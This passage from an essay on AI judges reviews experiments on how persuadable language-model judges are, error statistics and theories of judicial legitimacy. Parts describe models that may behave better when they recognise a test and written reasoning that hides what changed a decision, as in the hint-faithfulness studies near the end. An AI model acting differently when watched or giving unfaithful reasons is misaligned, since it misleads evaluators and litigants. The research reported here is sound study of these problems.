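| GPT-5.1 | 72% / 73% | 17% / 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% / 79% | 18% / 16% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 87% / 90% | 24% / 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% / 78% | 26% / 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% / 76% | 22% / 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85% / 80% | 27% / 26% |
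| GPT-5-nano | 72% / 63% | 31% / 58% |
| Magistral / Mistral Small | 72% / 72% | 38% / 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71% / 71% | 31% / 28% |

Judges are supposed to be open to persuasion, and a better advocate may win by finding a good point that the other missed. Advocates in the study did slightly better when the researchers gave them a summary of the arguments from the real case, which suggests that legal content mattered as well as style.

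A low win rate is not always good either. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was probably close to guessing, even though its 63 percent win rate makes it look like the hardest judge to sway. It changed its decision in 58 percent of trials when the parties merely swapped places. Some such changes are ordinary variation between runs, and for the Gemini model all of them may be.

Suttle (2026) warns in *Judge Dread?* that persuadable AI judges would favour parties who can afford the best advocates. He adds that nobody knows whether human judges are less persuadable, because finding out would require experiments on judges. Such an experiment would give judges the same cases and arguments, and again assign the advocates to sides at random. Each case would need a different judge when the advocates swapped sides, because the first would remember it. If the better advocate won 70 percent of the time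 before an AI and 60 percent before humans, researchers would need about 170 human decisions to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

The closest thing so far is a small comparison in which two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments and said which argument in each pair was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs. Both graduates and the AI judges rated GPT-5.1 highest, but only the AI judges rated GPT-4o lowest. The AI judges may therefore have responded to features that lawyers do not notice or value.

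### Two calculations about errors

Suppose an AI judge decides 300 test cases and experts find no serious error. If its true rate of serious error were 1 percent, it would have a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, of avoiding one in all 300. At the usual 95 percent level of confidence, the test therefore rules out rates above about 1 percent but not lower rates. In general, *n* cases without an error rule out, at that level, rates above about 3/*n*.

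If 300 test cases contain no serious errors, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 percent, which would mean 10,000 serious errors in a million cases. To lower that limit to one error in 10,000 cases, the testers would need 30,000 cases without a serious error, and experts who could recognise such errors. The same test would leave the same uncertainty about a human judge, but one person decides far fewer cases. A judge who hears 300 cases a year with a 1 percent error rate would make about three serious errors a year.

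The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the AI will face. If that were true, GPT-5's 200 correct answers would put its error rate below 1.5 percent, but they came from 25 runs on each of eight versions of the same car accident. Posner and Saran accept that this is more like asking one person repeatedly than asking 200 people. The result is strong evidence about how GPT-5 decides this dispute, but much weaker evidence about how it would decide others.

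The second calculation concerns who suffers from the errors. Suppose 1,000 judges each decide 1,000 cases and get 5 percent of them wrong, with the mistakes scattered at random. They make 50,000 mistakes in a million cases, and everyone who comes to court has a 1 in 20 risk of a wrong decision. Now suppose one AI system decides all one million cases correctly except for 50,000 valid claims by lodgers for the return of a deposit, all of which it rejects. The AI has the same 95 percent score as the judges, but a lodger with a valid claim to a deposit would always lose.

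The lodgers can complain of more than bad luck, because the court has in effect withdrawn the law's protection from them. They may also find it harder to discover what has gone wrong. If judges disagree about deposits, a losing lodger can point to others who won, but the AI treats all lodgers alike. But once someone notices the fault, a single correction can fix it for every future lodger, which would be impossible with 50,000 unrelated slips.

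GPT-4.1 made errors of this kind in the car-accident experiment. It was right 50 percent of the time, close to the judges' 52 percent, but it was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run, apparently because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived. The judges were right 77 percent of the time under Wyoming's rule and 46 percent under South Dakota's standard.

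Statisticians call errors correlated when they tend to fall on the same cases. Human errors can be correlated too, for example when most judges in a region share a prejudice. In the South Dakota version where nine judges misunderstood the driver's move, GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions. Volokh's idea of letting several programs vote and Hasday's idea of following the majority of judges both work much less well when the voters' errors are correlated.

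Testers can find errors concentrated in certain types of claim by reporting a separate score for each type, as long as they think of the right types. A single overall score can also hide other faults. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Judge's Verdict* that an AI grader's marks can correlate perfectly with human marks and still all be too harsh.

### From the test to real cases

Courts sometimes get cases that no tester would think to include. Posner and Saran ask whether an AI that reproduced every past decision would still match human judges in cases outside that record. The law can also change. Kansas's highest court struck down the damages cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the car-accident experiment. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the old materials and asked whether Kansas had a cap, it answered yes every time. This was the right answer for the experiment,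 but a working judge should notice when the materials are out of date.

Human judges also make mistakes in unusual cases, perhaps just as often. But different judges will try different answers, which an appeal court can compare, while a single system may repeat the same bad answer everywhere it is used. Testers can reduce this problem by inventing difficult cases, but they can't test for kinds of cases that nobody has imagined.

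Parties can also learn to exploit a fixed system, as Volokh warned. Lawyers already tailor their arguments to particular judges, but what works on one judge may fail with the next. Suttle and Lillis found several weaknesses that parties could exploit in an AI judge. The Qwen models favoured the side that made more separate arguments, and Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its earlier decision in 11 to 18 percent of trials when it received only an argument against that decision, and in 55 to 66 percent when the researchers also showed it the decision.

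A court can guard against the weaknesses it knows about. For instance, it could run each case twice, switching the order of the parties, and send the case to a human if the results differ. Testers who deliberately attack the system will find more weaknesses. But the parties will keep looking for weaknesses after the test is over, so the testers have to as well.

A test result also applies only to the version tested, and a provider may change its model without telling the court. The newer version may be worse at a particular task. GPT-4.1, released after GPT-4o, followed the law in 50 percent of the car-accident runs, compared with GPT-4o's 90 percent. Google withdrew the preview of Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis had finished their experiments, so they had to use its successor for the rest. When Posner and Saran later repeated their war-crimes appeal experiment with the same settings,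 24 of GPT-4o's 100 decisions changed, although the overall pattern held.

Human judges change as they age or revise their opinions, but they do not all change overnight, as AI judges running on the same model can. Better testing can largely fix this weakness. A court could license one fixed version and test any replacement before using it. It would have the most control over a model that it can download and run on its own computers. But of the downloadable models in the experiment, DeepSeek and Qwen3-32B were among the easiest for a better advocate to sway.

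A model that recognises tests is a harder problem. If it decides more carefully when it identifies a case as a test, its score will overstate how well it handles real cases. People also behave differently when someone is watching, and the judges in these experiments knew that their decisions would not affect a real defendant or accident victim. But assessors can usually examine a human judge's record in real cases, while a new AI may have only its test results.

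In one version of their test, Posner and Saran told GPT-5 that it was taking part in an experiment, and it still followed the law every time. It had probably not memorised the answers, because it could not name the study that the materials came from and more than once credited them to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. But these results do not show how it would decide if it thought a real person's compensation depended on its decision, since it may have recognised the case as an exercise even when it wasn't told.

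Adding more exercises would not solve this problem, because the AI could recognise those too. A court could instead have the AI and human judges decide the same real cases, without telling the AI whose decision would count. The AI would have no artificial cases to recognise, though it might still work out from its instructions that its decisions had no effect.

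## What gives anyone the right to decide for others

Suppose a woman forges a law degree and a letter of appointment and sits as a judge for ten years. She hears both sides fairly, her judgments are faultless, and no appeal against them succeeds. A clerk discovers the forgery just after she dies. Do the people she ruled against still owe the money she ordered them to pay?

If premise 4 is true and only output bears on fitness for the role, the clerk has discovered nothing important. A diploma is only evidence that someone can do the job, and ten years of faultless judgments are better evidence. The judge's dishonesty might have been a reason to worry about her future decisions, but she will make no more. Anyone who still thinks her orders lacked something must think that what was missing had to come from outside the judgments.

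### Judges without a valid appointment

The English Court of Appeal dealt with a milder version of this case in *Coppard v Customs and Excise* (2003). A man whom the tax authorities had made bankrupt in breach of an agreement had won only £2 in damages. He then learned that the judge, Richard Seymour, had no authority to sit in the High Court, because officials had forgotten to arrange it. The appeal judges called Seymour's judgment "legally impeccable", but they upheld it under the de facto officer doctrine, by which the acts of an official with a defective appointment can be valid if people generally took him to hold the office. They reasoned that the doctrine gives such a judge the authority that he and everyone else believed he had. The quality of Seymour's judgment therefore did not replace authority, which the court had to supply afterwards.

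Seymour believed that he was entitled to hear the case. The Court of Appeal held that the doctrine cannot help someone who knows that he is not a judge, or who shuts his eyes to it, even if everyone else believes he is one. Under that rule, all the impostor's judgments are void. One of the judges, Lord Justice Sedley, had earlier seen a case for the opposite rule. If the doctrine exists to keep the courts stable, a judge's private knowledge should make no difference to people who relied on his judgments. But Sedley also thought that validating such acts "goes entirely against the grain".

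In *Lucia et al. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a defective appointment was enough for a new hearing. After nine days of testimony, an in-house judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, had fined Raymond Lucia $300,000 over his marketing of a retirement strategy and banned him from the investment industry for life. SEC staff had picked this judge, although the Constitution lets only the president, a court or the head of a department appoint officers. The Supreme Court ordered a new hearing without asking whether the decision was right. It required a different official because the first could not be expected to look at the case afresh, even if the SEC had since appointed him properly. Lucia had objected in time, and the Court had already refused, in *Ryder v. United States* (1995), to use the de facto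 officer doctrine to uphold decisions by improperly appointed judges against timely objections.

An AI that openly decided cases without a license would be in a weaker position than Seymour, because everyone would know it had no license. In *Adams v Adams* (1971), an English court refused to recognise a divorce granted by a judge in Rhodesia whose appointment under a breakaway constitution was widely known to be invalid.

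These cases also cast doubt on premise 1, that the point of the role is to produce good decisions. The de facto officer doctrine protects poor judgments as well as good ones. Courts exist partly to end disputes, and they could not do this if losing parties could reopen any case by finding a formal defect in the judge's appointment.

However, rules about appointments do not determine whom a legislature should appoint. A defender of the output argument can agree that the impostor's orders were void and add that the state should have given someone so skilled a real appointment. A bolder defender would say that making good decisions gives the decider a right to be obeyed. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory comes closest to supporting this claim.

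### Raz's service conception

Raz holds that authority is legitimate when it serves the people subject to it. In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Hershovitz (2003) explains the parts of this "service conception" before criticising it. Suppose, for example, that two neighbours disagree about who must pay for a collapsed garden wall.

According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people it orders. When a judge settles a dispute between neighbours over a collapsed shared wall, those reasons include the title deeds, the cause of the collapse and the law on shared walls, but not which neighbour the judge likes better.

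The test of legitimacy is the normal justification thesis: someone normally has authority over you if you are likely to act better on the reasons you already have by following their orders than by deciding for yourself. If two neighbours dispute a debt, and each would be right about such debts 60 percent of the time while a judge would be right 85 percent of the time, both do better by obeying the judge.

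According to the pre-emption thesis, an order replaces some of the reasons for and against an action, instead of being one more reason to weigh. A neighbour who obeys the judge only when he agrees with her is always acting on his own view, so he is still right only 60 percent of the time. To benefit from her better judgment, he has to obey even when he thinks she is wrong, though he is free to keep thinking so.

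Raz also accepts that people should make some choices themselves, even if someone else would choose better. This is often called the independence condition. His examples include choosing a career and friends. A government might know which career would suit a student best, but it has no right to assign it.

Raz's theory does not require an authority to be human or to have a conscience, a mandate from voters or a formal appointment, and his test of legitimacy fits premise 1 well. In one respect it is easier to pass than Volokh's. An AI that was right 80 percent of the time would lose a contest against judges who were right 85 percent of the time, but the neighbours would still do better by following it than by relying on themselves.

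In other respects Raz's test is harder to pass. Neighbours who follow a persuasive but mistaken ruling do not act better on their reasons, so the AI has to be right; output indistinguishable from a human's and high marks from a panel are not enough. It also has to be right about the particular people and questions before it. Hershovitz gives the example of a doctor who has authority about medicines over a patient who knows nothing about them, but perhaps not over a patient who is also a doctor. Similarly, the AI in the earlier example, which was otherwise accurate but rejected every lodger's valid claim to a deposit, could have authority over most other litigants, but those lodgers would do better to trust their own reading of the lease.

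People must also be able to find out that an authority is legitimate. Placani (2021) calls this requirement crucial to Raz's account and doubts that authorities can meet it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) adds that an AI far more capable than its subjects would threaten their ability to evaluate it. This is less of a problem for an AI about as good as a human judge, since experts could check its decisions.

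Following the order also has to help. If the courts will enforce a human judge's ruling about the wall and ignore the AI's, a neighbour who obeys the AI may end up paying twice. An unlicensed AI would therefore have little authority over lawsuits, however accurate it was. A license would remove this obstacle, and Raz's theory requires little else. If he is right, a legislature that licenses an AI of proven accuracy creates a legitimate judge, and a litigant cannot dispute its right to decide merely because it is a machine.

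The independence condition hardly restricts AI judges, because two neighbours in a dispute cannot each decide who pays. It matters more in schools, where an AI examiner could have authority to mark a chemistry paper but not to assign pupils to careers based on their marks, even if the pupils would end up better off.

### Does knowing better make someone the boss?

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, ask the reader to imagine a friend who invests recklessly and spends on impulse. You would manage the friend's money much better, but this does not entitle you to manage it.

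Darwall's (2011) objection to Raz in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* helps explain why. The friend has an excellent reason to do as you say, but Darwall argues that reasons like this are the wrong kind to establish authority. People under someone's authority are accountable for obeying. If your friend ignores your advice and loses her savings, she has been foolish, but she has not disobeyed you and does not have to answer to you for it.

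Raz thinks his theory already covers this. His 2006 revision and defense of it, *The Problem of Authority*, presents the standing to make demands as part of the problem that the service conception addresses. In his view, if subjecting your will to someone else's is justified, there is no further question about that person's right to demand it. He could also say that people's own money is partly theirs to manage badly, so the independence condition rules out taking over the friend's finances.

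Suppose a wise passer-by announces which neighbour must pay for the wall. This second reply does not cover her case, because the neighbours cannot each decide that question alone. Yet they hardly seem guilty of disobedience if they ignore her. Raz's best answer is that her ruling would not settle the dispute, because nobody would enforce it.

The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. He accepts that some people know better than others, but argues that political power must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. They might also disagree about AI judges. For example, a formalist and a realist could disagree about whether GPT-5's rulings in the car-accident experiment were better than the federal judges'.

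Another critic, Kenneth Himma, objects that Raz puts no limits on what a legitimate authority may order. Tucker (2012), in *The Limits of Razian Authority*, replies that Raz does limit an authority's jurisdiction, though "reluctantly and equivocally". Tucker finds Hershovitz's objection more powerful than Himma's.

Hershovitz objects that if the wise passer-by had an army, she would seem to pass Raz's test, because she could enforce her rulings as well as get them right. But she would be a dictator. Hershovitz thinks a government can decide well and still be illegitimate because of how it decides. People with no part in government lose some control over their own lives. They also lose their standing as equals, which matters especially on moral questions, where it is hard to say who the experts are. He concludes that "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right".

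Raz agrees that taking part in politics is valuable in itself and may justify accepting "some shortfall" in other respects. But he thinks democracy's legitimacy depends on making sound decisions, while Hershovitz thinks it comes mainly from elsewhere. Hershovitz admits that even a fair procedure would lose its value if it kept producing disasters. He also argues that if Raz's defenders counted a fair procedure among the reasons people already have, Raz's test would become empty, because it would fit any theory of legitimacy that turned out to be true.

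Hershovitz writes mainly about how communities make laws. Judges do not put their cases to a vote, and many democracies do not elect them. So his objection has little force against an AI that applies laws passed by an elected legislature, if the legislature also gave it the job. It has more force against an AI that makes new law. This difference would help Volokh explain why citizens may insist on humans for a ruling on abortion but not for an ordinary criminal trial. They can claim an equal say on whether abortion should be legal, but not on whether a particular defendant committed a robbery. Even so, an all-human council of judges would give citizens much less of a say than a vote would.

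### Authorisation by voters

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) develops a democratic account of authority with AI in mind. He argues that power must serve justified ends, follow proper procedures, and be held by someone with a right to it. In his view, a person who uses power well may have a strong claim to authority, but does not have it until the political community grants it. Stone and Mittelstadt make the same point by asking why Magistrate Smith, rather than Joe, may decide someone's bail. Smith's ability to decide well does not settle this, because Joe might have it too.

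Lazar thinks only democratic authorisation can give someone the right to govern others. Power over other people makes the relationship unequal, but less so if those people authorise the power and can withdraw it. The authorisation also has to be public. Lazar imagines a town that has a computer choose 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of them. When one of them orders you to pick up some litter, you cannot tell whether he is really a constable, so Lazar concludes that the town has not given him authority. A legislature that wanted AI judges would likewise have to state publicly which system may decide which cases. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which opacity makes even an accurate system less legitimate.

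In *Lecture I: Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar argues that government by algorithm can be proper if it meets the same three standards. But according to his research group, the MINT Lab, he and Lorenzo Manuali argue that language models should not be used for formal democratic decisions. That would stop an AI from voting on its own license, but not necessarily from judging under a license that humans had approved.

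A legislature could grant such a license by ordinary statute, unless the constitution reserves judging for humans. But Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, argues that if people effectively control an AI system, they exercise power through it. A system that escapes their control may exercise power itself. Lazar points out that the head of the company behind COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, could affect bail decisions across dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to use a different definition of fairness. If the maker of an AI judge can change it at will, licensing it gives the maker power over the courts.

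Democratic authorisation would therefore have to cover important design choices as well as the decision to use AI. One is whether a risk-scoring program should err towards jailing people who would not reoffend or towards releasing people who would. Stone and Mittelstadt think reasonable people will disagree about this, so they propose to give citizens equal influence over such decisions, though they do not think every citizen has to vote on every technical detail. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes that the public write the principles that govern AI systems.

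Public control also creates a danger, because a government that could retrain the AI judge after every unwelcome ruling could control future cases without dismissing anyone. Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, is optimistic that AI can be less discriminatory than human judges but worries that advanced AI could undermine judicial independence. A legislature would need a way to withdraw the license that did not also let it dictate results.

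On this account, good output is not enough to give someone authority, and it is necessary only up to a point. A judge with a democratic mandate can be mediocre and still have authority, but a court that got nearly everything wrong would lose its claim to obedience.

### Consent and legal appointment

Private parties can sometimes give an AI authority over themselves without a vote. Two companies could agree to let an AI settle their disputes, unless the law requires a human arbitrator, as French law does. Good output is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of authority. If the companies agree to toss a coin over the cost of a late delivery, the loser ought to pay, even though the result has nothing to do with who is right. Without an agreement, even the world's best arbitrator has no authority over them.

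But consent has to be informed and voluntary. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that most people can understand AI systems well enough to consent to them, and note that a criminal defendant cannot choose a different court. Poor people also tend to have fewer alternatives, so they would be more likely to be subject to systems they had not truly consented to. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent works, at best, for low-stakes decisions. Businesses with good lawyers may be an exception, which gives Volokh a moral reason as well as a practical one to begin with arbitration.

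Raz gives consent a smaller role. Hershovitz reports that Raz thinks consent to a government is effective only if the government passes an independent test of legitimacy, so a promise to obey a wicked ruler does not make the ruler legitimate.

The impostor lacked a legal appointment. A legislature can open many posts to AI by changing the statutes that create them, but not posts that the constitution reserves for humans. In the United States, an AI with a large enough role might raise a constitutional question even if a human signed its decisions. Lucia follows an earlier case about Tax Court officials who ran trials but, in major cases, could only propose a decision for a regular judge to adopt. They still counted as officers because they held a permanent position and had significant powers, such as taking testimony and ruling on evidence. It is unclear how the courts would apply this rule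 to a machine. A program that only drafted opinions would have far less power than those officials.

A valid appointment makes an official's orders legally binding, even if the orders are mediocre, but it does not guarantee normative legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, where it was right to enforce the law against murder although the regime enforcing it was illegitimate. That regime could have appointed a judge in full accordance with its law, but an appointment gives someone the right to decide only if whoever made it had the right to make it.

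Defenders of the output argument can still use it to argue that the legislature should license AI. Winter suggests that society may have an obligation to adopt AI that judges better than humans. His main evidence is the New York bail study, in which the statistical model could have reduced crime and racial disparities at the same time. If he is right, people wrongly jailed by a worse human judge have grounds to complain that the legislature refused to license the AI. But even if the legislature has a duty to license the AI, the AI has no right to judge until it does. Similarly, a government may have a duty to appoint more judges when prisoners wait years for trial, but even the best lawyer in the country may not hear their cases before being appointed.

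## Whether a decision needs a decider who understands its reasons

Suppose two properly appointed judges dismiss the same claim for unpaid wages, in judgments that match word for word. One judge read the evidence and found the employer's payslips convincing. The other tossed a coin before opening the file, then wrote the best justification for the result. If an appeal court learned of the coin toss, it would presumably set the second judgment aside, even though it could find no fault in the text.

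A defender of the output argument can explain this without giving up premise 4. A judge who tosses coins will get many other cases wrong, so the coin matters because of its effect on results. To test whether a judge's method matters in itself, we have to imagine a judge whose method has nothing to do with legal reasons but whose judgments are as good as anyone's.

### A robot on the Supreme Court

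Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, imagine that surgeons operate on the Chief Justice of the United States after a kidnapping attempt and discover that he is a machine. In the story, the robot went to Harvard Law School, made its career without interference from its manufacturer, and wrote landmark decisions, and nobody could tell it from a human. Kerr and Mathen ask whether it matters that a machine wrote the reasons.

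Kerr and Mathen doubt that the robot could swear a meaningful oath of office or follow rules. The second doubt comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In his best-known example, a pupil learns to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2. The pupil makes no mistakes up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and insists that this continues the series in the same way. The teacher can explain the instruction in more words, but the pupil can misunderstand those too. Kerr and Mathen adopt a reading on which 1,002 is the right continuation because of a shared practice in which people count, teach and correct one another.

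In a passage that Volokh quotes, they conclude that nobody can learn to follow a legal rule by studying it alone. People learn by joining a "form of life", the customs and shared reactions that give the rule its use. A robot has had no childhood or adolescence, so it lacks the history that everyone else in the legal system shares. A rule-follower must also treat the rule as binding, as a driver does when stopping at a red light on an empty road. Someone who notices that cars tend to stop at red lights has only found a regularity. If judging requires following rules, a robot that cannot follow them is not really judging.

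COHUBICOL's *The Nature of Rules Inferred by Way of ALI* (2021), slides from a research project on computational law, makes a similar point about tacit knowledge. Judges have to cope with the same kinds of facts as the people they judge. For example, a judge in a housing case has probably lived in a cold flat, or at least been cold.

Many human judges have not met the requirement of sharing a community's life. As the legal scholar Afrouzi (2024) points out in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, colonial judges ruled on communities to which they did not belong. The argument from learning also applies less well to language models than to a machine loaded with rules. Language models learn from a vast written record of people applying rules, arguing about them and correcting each other. They have not lived in that practice themselves, and we cannot tell from Wittgenstein's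 example whether the written record is enough.

Volokh replies that "rule-following is as rule-following does", and compares two invented machines. Judge Hal contains the rules of law, with instructions for applying them and resolving conflicts between them. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the binding precedents, which looks nothing like ordinary rule-following. Volokh would prefer Robby if its opinions persuaded the panel more often than Hal's or the average judge's, and he would choose Hal on the same basis.

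This reply assumes that a panel can tell from a sample of opinions whether their author will keep applying the rules correctly. But Wittgenstein's pupil would pass any test that stopped at 1,000. Robby could agree with the panel in all ten test cases, then apply the same precedent in the eleventh in a way no lawyer would recognise. A human judge could do this too, but years of shared upbringing and training give us some reason to expect a human to go on as other lawyers do. So even someone who cares only about results has a reason to ask how Robby works.

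The reply also depends on evaluators who can follow rules themselves, since Robby's opinions count as consistent with the law only because the panel finds them so. It cannot persuade someone who thinks that following the law is part of a judge's job, because it assumes that only the results matter.

### The Martian and the syntax monster

Some objections to AI judges concern what the technology cannot yet do. For example, Linna and Linna (2025) conclude in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that current techniques fall short on tasks that need discretion and transparent reasoning. Better technology could remove such objections. Afrouzi wants an objection that would apply even to an AI that never made a mistake.

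He borrows a Martian from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The Martian knows the position of every particle in a universe where physics determines everything, so it can calculate exactly what ink marks a human judge would have put on the page. A second creature, the syntax monster, makes the same prediction from statistical patterns in existing texts. Both always predict the judge's exact words.

Suppose the Martian takes over as judge and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian can only answer that the particles were arranged in a way that would have led a human judge to print this order. That explains where the order came from but gives Tom no reason to pay. The syntax monster's answer gives him no reason either, and nor would a human judge's if she could only say that she had skipped lunch. Afrouzi sees no such problem if the monster replaces an economist who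 forecasts markets, because nobody expects a forecast to justify anything.

His argument against AI judges has three premises:

- A judge's decision should have a normative basis, meaning that it should rest at least partly on a rule, a precedent or some other value that could count as a justification.
- An AI bases its decisions only on correlations, or perhaps on causes, whatever reasons it prints.
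- Correlations and causes are the wrong kind of thing to justify a legal decision.

An AI's decision therefore lacks the basis it should have, even if every word matches a human judge's. Afrouzi concludes that states should not hand judging over to AI.

The third premise is plausible for questions of law. A judge who learns that courts usually rule for landlords has not yet found a reason to rule for the landlord in this case. The other two premises are more doubtful.

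Courts partly support the requirement of a normative basis. Appeal courts send cases back because the reasons were wrong, and a judge who tossed a coin seems to have wronged the losing party. But courts mostly examine a judge's written reasons, and the highest court in Chubut refused to examine a judge's private deliberation. Juries give no reasons, which Afrouzi calls a powerful objection to his argument. He suggests that jurors decide questions of fact, for which correlations may be good enough, or that each juror has a reason even if the jury as a whole does not. He is not sure that either answer works and is willing to limit his argument to trials without juries.

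The requirement is also very easy for humans to meet. Mechanically applying a rule is enough, and Afrouzi says in a footnote that even a tyrant's whim is, though a whim will often fail to justify the decision. Someone jailed on a whim surely has a worse complaint than someone who correctly loses a case before the syntax monster. If so, lacking a normative basis is only one of several possible defects in a decision, and not always the most serious.

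Afrouzi's best defence of the requirement concerns cases with no right answer in advance. When two results are equally defensible, one is right partly because a good process led to it, and he thinks a process that decides by reasons is better than one that decides by particles. He accepts that the real question is how much people would give up for such reasons, so his argument has to be weighed against delay and error. He blames much of the delay on underfunded courts, a problem governments could fix without AI.

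### Does AI only predict?

The premise about correlations must cover every relevant AI system, present and future. Afrouzi illustrates it with content moderation software, which predicts whether a human moderator would flag a post. He thinks an AI judge would similarly predict which result humans would consider correct.

GPT-5's results in Posner and Saran's car-accident experiment don't fit the simplest version of this. It chose the legally correct state in every run, while federal judges did so about half the time, so it was not predicting what those judges would do. Afrouzi could answer that it was predicting what experts would call correct. But developers now also train models to write out a long series of steps before they answer, using reinforcement learning, which rewards desired results.

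Suppose such a model writes that the law of the place of the accident applies, that the accident happened in Kansas, and that Kansas law therefore governs. Suppose also that it would have answered differently under a different rule. Then the rule helped to produce the decision, which is all that Afrouzi requires of a human judge. He would object that each step is still a statistical prediction. But each step of a human judge's reasoning also depends on neurons firing, and he does not count that against human judges because he thinks reasoning happens at a higher level than neurons.

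Afrouzi rejects this comparison. In his view, a computer's circuits correspond to the neurons and its statistical processes to the reasoning. That fairly describes a program that turns facts into a score. But if a model's written steps affect its answer, those steps are a further level, and he has not shown that rules cannot operate there. He places human reasons in conscious reasoning, yet he allows that an AI could be conscious and fully understand its judgments. He would need to explain why such an AI's reasoning still did not count.

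Volokh makes his AI judge sound more like the Martian than he needs to. He asks it for reasons that support its decision and deliberately doesn't ask why it reached that decision. Afrouzi objects that bystanders could supply supporting reasons for the Martian's orders too. But Volokh's AI picks the result with the most persuasive opinion, so a better argument for Tom could have changed the result. A human judge who drafts an opinion for each side and keeps the stronger one works in much the same way, except that she should choose the opinion for its soundness rather than its persuasiveness.

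The second premise therefore describes AI systems least well when their written reasons affect their decisions.

### Taking part in the decision

Tom may want his own arguments to make a difference to the decision. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller built an account of courts on this idea. *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) distinguishes ways of making decisions by how the people affected take part. Citizens take part in an election by voting, and the parties to a contract by negotiating. Litigants take part in a court's decision by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. If the judge is insane, bribed or hopelessly prejudiced, litigants can still talk for as long as they like, but they are no longer taking part, because the judge is not open to their arguments.

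A machine can meet at least part of Fuller's condition, because the condition concerns what can affect the decision. The Martian does surprisingly well because it predicts a human judge who listens to Tom, so a better argument from Tom might change the prediction. D'Amato's computer does worse because it only scores the facts against earlier cases and gives Tom no way to argue that those cases were wrong.

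Suttle and Lillis found that the better advocate won more than half the time, which suggests that language models do respond to arguments. But some of their AI judges also changed many decisions when the parties merely swapped places. A litigant cannot counter the effect of position with proofs or arguments, so an AI that is very sensitive to it offers only part of what Fuller describes.

Fuller also thought that courts should normally give reasons. Without them, the parties have to take it on faith that the judge understood their arguments and took them into account. Stated reasons can reassure the parties of this only if they are the reasons that led to the decision. An AI could summarise Tom's main argument accurately and reject it politely, even if the argument could never have changed the result.

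In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that applying a law to a person is unlike deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because a person has a point of view and can explain it. A landlord may see unpaid rent as a simple debt, while the tenant sees it as the only way to get the heating repaired. On Waldron's view, legal procedure respects the tenant by making the court attend to her account before it decides.

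If Waldron's idea requires only that the tenant can give her account and that it can affect the decision, an AI could satisfy it. But it may also require someone to understand how the situation looked to her. In that case, the doubts about whether an AI shares our form of life apply again, and a blind comparison of judgments cannot resolve them, because an AI that understood nothing could write the same sympathetic sentences. This requirement would be hard to enforce even against humans, though. A tired judge hearing the fiftieth rent case of the week may not understand much either, and the judgment will usually stand.

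### Reasons stated and reasons that moved the decision

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it seems reasonable to a reader, and faithful if it reflects what produced the decision. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that an unfaithful legal explanation can look principled while hiding bias. If an AI evicts a tenant because of her foreign-sounding name but writes that she missed a deadline, she will spend her appeal arguing about the deadline instead of the bias.

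One way to test faithfulness is to add a hint to a question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with various hints, such as an answer suggested by the user. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged it. It did in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of these cases, depending on the model. An earlier experiment of the same kind found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact figures depend on the method.

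Using a keyword count, Young found that the models acknowledged the hints about 87.5 percent of the time in the reasoning they wrote before answering, but only about 28.6 percent of the time in their answers. A litigant who received only the final judgment would be like someone who read only the answers. A court could also publish the earlier reasoning, if the provider supplied it. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, used a commercial model whose provider charged for substantial hidden reasoning but never returned it.

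*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested whether models' legal verdicts depend on the law they cite. In its example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters. The model decides whether this violated the right to private life, then whether the same facts violated the ban on torture. Seven open models named the correct authority in 66.7 to 100 percent of their outputs. The table shows how often various changes altered the verdict, from the least to the most sensitive model.

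| What the researchers changed | Should the verdict change? | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| The name of a cited precedent, replaced with "Doe v. Roe" | Usually not | 0–21.7% |
| The wording of a human rights question, with the same meaning | No | 13.8–23.3% |
| The human rights article in question | Sometimes | 31.0–58.6% |
| The contractual obligation in question, in cases where the right answer differed | Always | 50.0–66.7% |

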